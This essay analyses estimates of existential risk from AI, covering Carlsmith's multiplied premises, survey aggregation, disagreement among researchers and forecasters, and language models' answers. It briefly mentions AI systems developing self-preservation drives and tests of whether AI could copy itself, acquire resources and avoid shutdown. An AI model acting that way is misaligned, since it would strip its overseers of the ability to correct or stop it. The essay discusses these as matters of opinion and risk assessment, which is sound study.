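Soares's main complaint is that the method invites the multiple-stage fallacy. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50%, the final probability depends mostly on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the format more than the evidence.

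The problem is worst when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and three steps all depend on this. Each step has an 80% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it's easy. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three together gives 9%. The correct figure is 26%, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. The second step has a 72% chance if the first has happened, and the third has a 79% chance if the first two have. People who don't raise their estimates enough at each step will get a total that is too low.

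Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that their probability should be tiny, as with the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. If the steps share a cause, he thought it was better to make that cause a premise. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to 4.6%. This is a weak test, because he was already used to the longer version and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

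Some evidence suggests that adding steps lowers the probability people arrive at. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 percentage points higher than the product of his estimates for the individual steps. But both already suspected that the method gives low answers, and a direct estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

Soares also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. The same objection applies to his own argument, since AI could cause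 a catastrophe even if some of his six premises were false.

He accepted this and called his estimate a lower bound. It omits cases where someone might build APS systems out of curiosity or release a dangerous one by accident, though he thought these would add only a percentage point or two. It also leaves out people using AI to seize power, which he never meant to include. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that all six premises are true, and a 35–40% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

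Another way to test a total is to split it by date. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Kokotajlo argued that Carlsmith should see at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035, and at least a 50% chance of catastrophe if they came that soon, because there would be little time to prepare. Those figures alone would imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2035, so the figure for 2070 should be much higher. Carlsmith rejected the 50%. His last five premises together give about an 8% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible. At that rate, a 10% chance of early arrival would add less than one percentage point. The check is valid, but it leaves the two disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is if APS systems arrive early.

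Multiplying the probabilities into a single figure can also make the risk look more uniform than it is. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that properly accounting for uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise could mean that the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 75%. The total risk would still be 5%, but it would be the average of a world with a 0.6% risk and one with a 10% risk.

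### What a single question can hide

Asking directly about catastrophe avoids multiplying probabilities, but people may then overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith made the same point about shorter versions of his argument. A respondent who answers 10% might not notice that the estimate relies on a premise they would reject if they saw it written down.

People can also give the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave a total of 2%. Wallace thought APS systems probably wouldn't be feasible by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they were. The engineer was 90% sure they would be feasible but gave only a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage. If both learned that people could now build APS systems, Wallace's total should rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would stay below 3%. In another essay, Carlsmith notes that people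 whose low estimate depends partly on advanced AI not arriving can sometimes expect to become more worried as it gets closer, before they find out whether they were safe all along.

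## How widely the estimates differ, and why

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers each answered six questions, so their totals could differ widely. But people also disagree a lot when they all answer a single question with the same wording. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed their answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

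### The shape of the answers

That range means about one respondent in twenty, or some 66 people, answered zero or a figure that rounds to zero. About another 66 answered 70% or more. The answers in this second group account for at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean, more than a fifth of it.

The answers have a mean of 16% and a standard deviation, a common measure of spread, of 23 percentage points. These two figures describe the answers badly, because many answers are near zero and the rest form a long tail of higher values. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of the answers would lie within one standard deviation of the mean, which here is between −7% and 39%, but a probability can't be negative.

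People also favour round numbers. In the 2023 results, at most about 3% of respondents chose anything between 5% and 10%. Likewise, Grace and colleagues list 35 medians for the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, covering five outcomes and seven groups of respondents, and 32 of them are multiples of five. Rounding is sensible when nobody has the evidence to tell 5% from 6%, but it means that two groups with medians of 5% and 10% may be only one step apart on the scale people actually use.

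The XPT's forecasters gave much smaller numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, seven of the 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. The rest ranged from one in 100 billion to about 92%, with a 5th percentile of about one in a million, a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 37%. Including the zeros would lower the 5th percentile almost to zero and barely change the 95th.

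The XPT's forecasters disagreed less in percentage points than ESPAI's respondents did, but their 95th percentile estimate was almost 400,000 times their 5th. Estimates of 1% and one in a million differ by less than one percentage point, but the first is ten thousand times the second, which matters to a funder deciding whether to spend money on AI or on asteroids. The difference between 1% and 50% matters more to a government deciding whether to allow a technology at all.

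Forecasts for the near future differ by even larger ratios. The XPT's AI experts mostly put the chance of extinction by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their forecasts for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. This makes some sense, because two people who agree that advanced AI would be dangerous can still disagree about whether anyone could build it by then.

When a small group disagrees this much, its median is also unreliable. Grace and colleagues quote 95% intervals for the XPT medians, calculated by repeatedly resampling the actual answers to see how much the median changes. The interval runs from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median of 3%, and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The gap between the groups is very probably real, but the intervals overlap slightly, and "eight times as high" is not a precise measurement.

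### What a single summary hides

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The mean answer is 19.2% and the median is 5%. A third common summary, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 4.8%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p / (1 − p). A 20% chance has odds of 0.25, or one to four. The geometric mean of n people's odds is the nth root of their product. The five people's odds are roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. The fifth root of their product is 0.0499, which converts back to a probability of 0.0499 / 1.0499, or 4.8%.

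The geometric mean of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 3.7%, and that of the five probabilities of survival is 74%. These should total 100%, but they total only 78%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead avoids this inconsistency, because it makes no difference whether one starts from catastrophe or survival.

The three summaries respond very differently when one person changes their answer:

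| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| The 70% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| The 0.1% becomes exactly zero | 19.2% | 5% | 0% |
| The analyst drops that zero | 24.0% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes if a sceptic says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. It suits someone who thinks one of the five people is about right but has no idea which, because adopting the view of one picked at random would give a 19.2% chance of catastrophe. Unlike the other two summaries, means can be added and subtracted, which is needed to separate extinction from disempowerment. But one person who misreads the question and types 70% adds as much to the mean as seventy people who answer 1%.

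The median is best for describing typical opinion, since a few strange or attention-seeking answers can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If the two most worried people in the example lowered their estimates to 6% and 7%, the median would still be 5%, even though the group's views would have changed a great deal.

The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude and mean their small numbers seriously. It also gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled estimate becomes 9.1% either way. With the arithmetic mean, doubling the odds of the pooled 19.2% gives 32%, but doubling each person's odds before averaging gives 25%.

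The method fails when someone answers exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other answers are. An answer of 100% has the opposite effect, and if a group includes both, the result is undefined. Most people who answer zero surely mean "negligible", not that no evidence could ever change their mind, so the analyst has to choose a small number to replace it. In the example, replacing the zero with one in ten thousand gives a pooled estimate of 3.1%, and replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.3%. Dropping the answer gives 11.7%, which is higher only because it excludes the group's firmest sceptic.

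A large sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If one answer in twenty is zero, as in ESPAI, reading the zeros as one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand cuts the pooled odds by 44%. ESPAI's respondents may also not mean their small answers precisely, as the experiment with "1 in X" answers suggests, which makes the geometric mean risky to use there. The geometric mean is easier to defend for the XPT, where people spent months on their forecasts and many deliberately chose tiny numbers. After converting that tournament's forecasts of AI extinction into yearly risks and leaving out the zeros, the mean is about 22 times the geometric mean.

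Reporting a few percentiles beside the average takes little extra space and lets readers avoid most of these problems. In ESPAI's 2024 round, the median was 10%, which on its own is easy to mistake for agreement, but a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

### Disagreement is not a margin of error

The range from 0% to 70% shows how much respondents disagree, not how far their average is from the truth. The true probability could lie outside that range. Grace and colleagues point out that when answers differ widely, few can be close to the truth, but the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

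That hope depends on people making different mistakes. If everybody has read the same few articles, or imagines AI on the model of the same films, averaging won't remove the error they share. When each pair of people's errors has a correlation of r, the average of n people is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are independent. With r at just 0.1, the 1,321 respondents would be worth about ten independent ones. Nobody knows the real value of r, because nobody knows the true probability against which to measure the errors. But a large sample mainly makes the survey a better measure of opinion, and does far less to make that opinion right.

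### How little background explains

The answers in ESPAI don't seem to depend mainly on where people live or work, since dividing respondents by background mostly doesn't separate high answers from low ones. On the extinction questions, the medians differed by only five percentage points between respondents who had studied in different regions, with Asia higher, by four between those who had given the subject more and less prior thought, and not at all between academia and industry.

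These gaps are much smaller than the disagreement within each group. Suppose the respondents were split into two equal halves whose means differed by ten percentage points, which is more than any of the gaps in the medians. With an overall standard deviation of 23 points, that split would account for less than 5% of the variance, the usual measure of how spread out answers are. Knowing that someone studied in Beijing rather than Berlin would therefore barely help in guessing their answer.

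Respondents who studied in Asia seem to expect AI to arrive earlier and have larger effects, both good and bad. They expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else and gave a median of 15% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% among those from North America. Sector made even less difference to the latter estimate, with medians of 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia.

Many researchers may not realise how far apart their colleagues are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". People who think their views are close to the mainstream have little reason to wonder why others think differently, though this question was about timing rather than risk.

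### Tools or agents

Beliefs about what AI is like are a more promising explanation. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, some twenty contacts of his own, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Among the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

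Field asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), not to estimate the probability of catastrophe. He then looked at which answers went together and found two sets of beliefs. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is mostly overstated. People with the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

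These outlooks could produce very different probabilities. Someone who thinks of AI as software, like a spreadsheet, may start near zero and want evidence of danger before going higher. They might answer 0.1% and consider even that high. Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of agent, cleverer than people and with its own aims, starts much higher because they need a reason to expect that humans will stay in charge. Responses to Field's open questions showed the same disagreement. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another complained that people rule out catastrophe as impossible.

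But correlated beliefs don't prove that experts fall into two camps, because the same statements would also go together if people were spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent". The average answers to most of the statements were close to the middle of the scale, including 3.06 for the claim that future AI systems will be tools without goals and 3.39 for the claim that self-preservation drives will emerge. Many people also mixed the two outlooks. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views by taking a 2% risk seriously and thinking that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

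The safety researchers were the clearest exception. On the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, they averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. They were also much more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. However, the group had at most about ten people, and many had come through the same fellowship.

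### Whether scepticism comes from unfamiliarity

Field's most quoted finding is that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. He asked about several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

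People who knew the concept better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in those answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.05 to −0.40. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. This difference is more striking, but the familiar group had fewer than thirty people, so 15% is about four of them.

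The safety researchers could account for much of this link. They know the vocabulary from their work, and they were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence were 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowing the concept made no difference among other AI researchers. Field doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would be the obvious way to check this.

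He did run an experiment that bears on the direction of cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents' views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid warning shifted views no more than the magazine article did.

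If most sceptics hadn't heard the arguments, we might expect hearing them to have a bigger effect. But the test was weak, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, which left about 22 readers for each text. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people learned the vocabulary of AI safety because they were already worried.

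### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up to the XPT in which 22 people focused on AI alone. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. The participants' views converged very little, and unfamiliarity can't explain the remaining disagreement because they had spent weeks arguing about the subject. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

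The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how common either view is. The participants' task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* makes the project's data public, including each participant's forecasts under the possible outcomes of each crux.

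One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer to even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

An invented example helps explain why a good crux narrows disagreement so little. A concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They think a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030, and they would go up to 25% if it did and down to 15% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.12% gives the sign only a 2% chance of appearing, and would go up to 1% if it did and stay at about 0.1% if it didn't. The gap between them starts at about 20 percentage points, and would widen to 24 if the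 sign appeared and shrink to 15 if it didn't.

Each also expects the other's estimate to shift more, on average, than their own. The sceptic thinks the sign almost certainly won't appear, so the concerned person's estimate will probably fall by nearly five points. The concerned person thinks their own estimate is as likely to rise as to fall, and that the sceptic's will rise by less than half a point on average. Both can be open-minded and still expect their estimates to be far apart in 2030.

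The two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked how likely AI was to have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%. These effects included extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being.

The sceptics' jump from 0.12% to 30% suggests they think AI could do harm and may eventually be hard to control. Much of the dispute may be about speed. Someone who expects AI to take centuries to transform the world can share many of the concerned group's fears and still think 2100 is too soon. But the question behind the 30% figure covered a wider set of harms as well as a longer period, and a world of miserable people is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. The institute could have separated the two effects by asking about existential catastrophe over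 a thousand years, or about the wider set of harms by 2100.

The wider outcome also leaves out disempowerment in which people live well under AI control, because they would report high well-being. The groups might agree that things could go badly in the long run but still disagree about who will be in control.

### Why 241 language models agree

Language models' estimates vary much less than human researchers' estimates. In November 2026 Kauk put ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that for the human researchers.

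Part of the contrast arises because Kauk asked each model five times and averaged its answers, whereas each researcher answered once. The models weren't very consistent from one run to the next, and only about half of the variance in single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings. Without the averaging, the standard deviation of the models' answers would be about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers', so most of the models' agreement doesn't come from averaging.

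The 241 models probably share many of their errors, so their answers are weaker evidence for 10% than 241 independent opinions would be. The models learned from heavily overlapping collections of text, which probably include ESPAI's own published results and many articles about them. Developers also use similar methods to train models to give measured, inoffensive answers, and "about 10%" is a safe answer about a controversial risk. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for shared errors implies that all 241 together would be worth about two independent judgements. The true correlation could easily be higher.

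Some of the differences between models are harder to attribute to copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models may have some knowledge of what they can do, but notes that the results don't establish this. A simpler explanation is that larger models have absorbed more writing by AI risk specialists, who tend to give higher figures than AI researchers in general. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher, although AI had advanced rapidly between their release dates. This pattern is more consistent with models converging on a widely published number than with models learning from their own growing abilities.

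Kauk asked the models what would most likely be behind an extinction-level disaster, and their answers also agreed on this. Of the four options offered, loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers and malicious use almost none. In the Cybernews poll of human researchers a month earlier, misuse was the most common choice for the biggest risk of the next ten years. The two questions differ, but the chatbots' answers don't show how divided AI researchers are.

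This could eventually affect the surveys. A respondent who has never thought about the question might well ask a chatbot for a reasonable answer. If enough people did so, the human answers would drift towards 10% and the spread would shrink, even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

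## Who counts as a relevant expert

How worried "the experts" are depends heavily on who gets that title. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The median respondent at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security put extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause at 25%. Someone who wants to defer to experts has to choose between such groups, and at least four kinds of knowledge could justify the choice:

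- **Technical knowledge of AI.** Conference authors have this, and so do the staff of AI companies.
- **A record of accurate forecasts.** This is what defines superforecasters.
- **Close study of the arguments about risk.** This is the daily work of risk specialists.
- **Knowledge of institutions, conflict and power.** Political scientists, historians, economists and security scholars have this.

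Few people have even two of the four. In Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the safety researchers knew the basic ideas of AI safety better than the academics did but were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning.

### Technical knowledge

AI researchers can judge better than most people which scenarios involving AI are technically possible. A researcher can probably explain, for example, what is wrong with the claim that AI can't be dangerous because it only repeats its training data, or the claim that any clever program could become superintelligent overnight.

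But someone can understand how today's AI systems work without knowing what their successors will do or how society will respond. An engineer in 1900 could have understood petrol engines perfectly and still not foreseen suburbs or climate change.

The first ESPAI paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, discusses whether AI researchers can foresee even technical progress. It cites a long-running study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But it also notes that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that averaging many people's predictions usually improves them.

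Some of that survey's predictions can now be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares them with what happened, but warns that dating a milestone is hard and subjective. The researchers' median date for AI to transcribe accented speech as well as a human was 2026, and Asterisk dates this to 2022. Their date for turning a video into a 3D model was also about five years too late. But they expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, and Asterisk judged that it still couldn't.

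Later errors were more one-sided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, researchers in the next ESPAI round thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay.

### A famous result about AI predictions, and its mistake

People often cite *How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), as proof that AI experts can't predict AI. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will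 arrive just before their own deaths.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the data recorded how each prediction was reached, not who was an expert. One of the eight options was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that someone relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it to mean that the person was an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as an expert for some predictions and a non-expert for others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

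Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' dates differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference doesn't show which group knows more. People who expected AGI to take a century would be less likely to spend their careers trying to build it, so the top row may reflect who enters the field.

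Only two of the study's findings still hold: many confident predictions had already failed, and most groups favoured dates soon enough to be exciting. Both concern timing, and someone who is bad at predicting when AI will arrive could still be good at judging how dangerous it would be. But estimating the risk by 2100 requires both skills.

### People inside the companies

Staff at the leading AI companies have evidence that other researchers lack, because they see systems before release and sometimes see systems that are never released. Portfolio says that ESPAI probably under-represents these staff. If so, the survey may be measuring somewhat outdated opinion.

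Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, best show how views inside and outside AI companies differ. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that does AI research, which could speed up its own development. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

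The company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to such systems through steady improvement, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experienced scientists struggle to recognise those ideas in advance. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, so most of the disagreement was about how quickly and easily it would happen.

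One former company researcher said people inside the labs are confident because they remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, and which objections turned out to be false. This is the best argument for listening to them, and it may get stronger. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI internal once it can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, outsiders will be judging the danger from older and weaker systems.

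But the interviews also show that a workplace can shape opinion. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and participants generally reported that their colleagues thought as they did. One participant said that people who raise the subject at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. A professor said academics assume that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. Both groups could be reporting the opinion that is comfortable where they work. Some participants also thought that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies.

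Employees of AI companies have reasons, mostly financial, to overstate the risk and to understate it. Describing AI as enormously powerful may impress investors, and a safety team may get a larger budget if its subject sounds urgent. But talk of extinction invites regulation that could lower the value of employees' shares, and few people like to think that their own work might kill everyone. Nobody has measured which pressures are stronger.

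In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), an academic AI researcher, considers the suspicion that AI companies' warnings are marketing. His impression is that many of the employees who speak up are entirely sincere, and he wonders whether any company would advertise a product by how much damage it could do.

A related argument is that company leaders can't believe their own warnings, since they carry on building. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% while their companies pressed ahead. Conitzer's game theory helps explain why this isn't good evidence of insincerity. Suppose building self-improving AI gives the builder a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to everyone, and that a second builder adds no further danger. A company deciding what to do faces these payoffs:

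| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| The company holds back | −r | 0 |

If the rival will build anyway, building is better by 1, however large r is. If the rival holds back, building makes sense only when r is less than 1. So a leader who thinks r is 1.5 would prefer that nobody built, but would still build if they were sure the rival would.

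The result depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger. If each project adds its own damage, building changes the company's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so a leader who thinks r is 1.5 should stop. A leader can therefore be sincere about the risk and still be too ready to believe that their own company adds little to it.

Company and university researchers may disagree less about the chance of catastrophe than about the speed of AI progress. ESPAI found no gap between the two groups on extinction, though its "industry" group includes many firms far from the frontier. Field and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations. Their interviews with seven company researchers show how some insiders think, but aren't enough to infer how insiders as a whole would answer ESPAI's question.

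### A record of accurate forecasts

Of these groups, only superforecasters had to demonstrate an ability to predict. They also have less at stake than company staff or risk specialists, because few of their careers depend on whether AI is dangerous.

Superforecasters proved themselves on short-range questions, which is one reason to doubt their long-range forecasts about AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that those questions, such as whether a country would enter a recession, were precisely worded and had clear answers, unlike questions about the future of human control over AI. Their skill might still carry over, because careful use of evidence helps with any question, or it might depend on frequent feedback, which this subject doesn't provide.

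The XPT's forecasts can now be partly tested, because 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

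| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts had given the real outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should, after one result like this, put roughly 72% of their trust in the experts and 28% in the superforecasters. All four results were largely the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent and raise the odds to about 65 to 1.

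The experts' advantage also didn't extend to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

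In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters' on AI but more wrong on hydrogen. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general, which happened to bring them closer on AI.

In an earlier contest, in 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. There too, progress was much faster than the forecasters expected, and they underestimated it again in his follow-up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI experts did even worse, but the sentence it quotes from Steinhardt is only about forecasters. Results from the XPT suggest instead that AI experts predict progress better than forecasters do.

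Superforecasters gave low estimates of human extinction only partly because they expected AGI to arrive late. Their median was still only 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Most of them seem to have doubted that advanced AI would kill everybody even if people built it, and test scores can't show whether they were right.

The accuracy check also doesn't directly help to choose between high and low estimates of long-term risk, because the correlations between those estimates and accuracy on the resolved questions were all close to zero. The low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores therefore seem less persuasive, since people with high actual accuracy didn't give lower estimates.

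The absence of a link is also weak evidence, because the participants were similarly skilled and many of the 38 questions had little to do with AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The group's median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

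More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has said so, that would count against both groups much more than their errors about test scores.

### Close study of the arguments

Risk specialists have spent longer than anyone else on the question itself. They know the standard objections, and they have often changed their minds about particular steps in the argument.

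The case against deferring to them is that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up the subject. An event at Harvard University shows how much this kind of selection might move a figure. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke there about his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, audience members answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general question. Among the 89 who also completed a survey afterwards, the mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who chaired the discussion. That is about three times the 16.2% mean among ESPAI's respondents in 2023.

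Differences in wording, answer format and date probably explain part of the gap, but a moderate selection effect could also produce such a number. Before the event, 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or more. In ESPAI's 2024 round, only 26% of respondents put it at even 25% or more. Selection alone would explain the audience's answers if the audience came from a population with those views and people at or above 40% were at least four times as likely as others to attend and fill in the survey. Such a difference is plausible for an evening talk with that title.

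Another question on the form allows a cleaner comparison because two earlier polls used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed since those polls, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Still, the gap of more than fifty points between two groups at the same university shows how little we can learn from an audience about people who did not attend.

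The Harvard study also measured how people's estimates changed after they heard the arguments. Before the talk, attendees who knew the subject well gave roughly the same estimates as those who didn't. Afterwards, the 15 who had known only a little raised theirs by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew. They may also have had no ready answer to a skilled speaker, or felt some pressure to agree with him. Whatever the reason, estimates that changed this much in an hour don't yet reflect close study.

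This gives some support to specialists, whose estimates are presumably harder to move with a single talk. But stable views can still be wrong.

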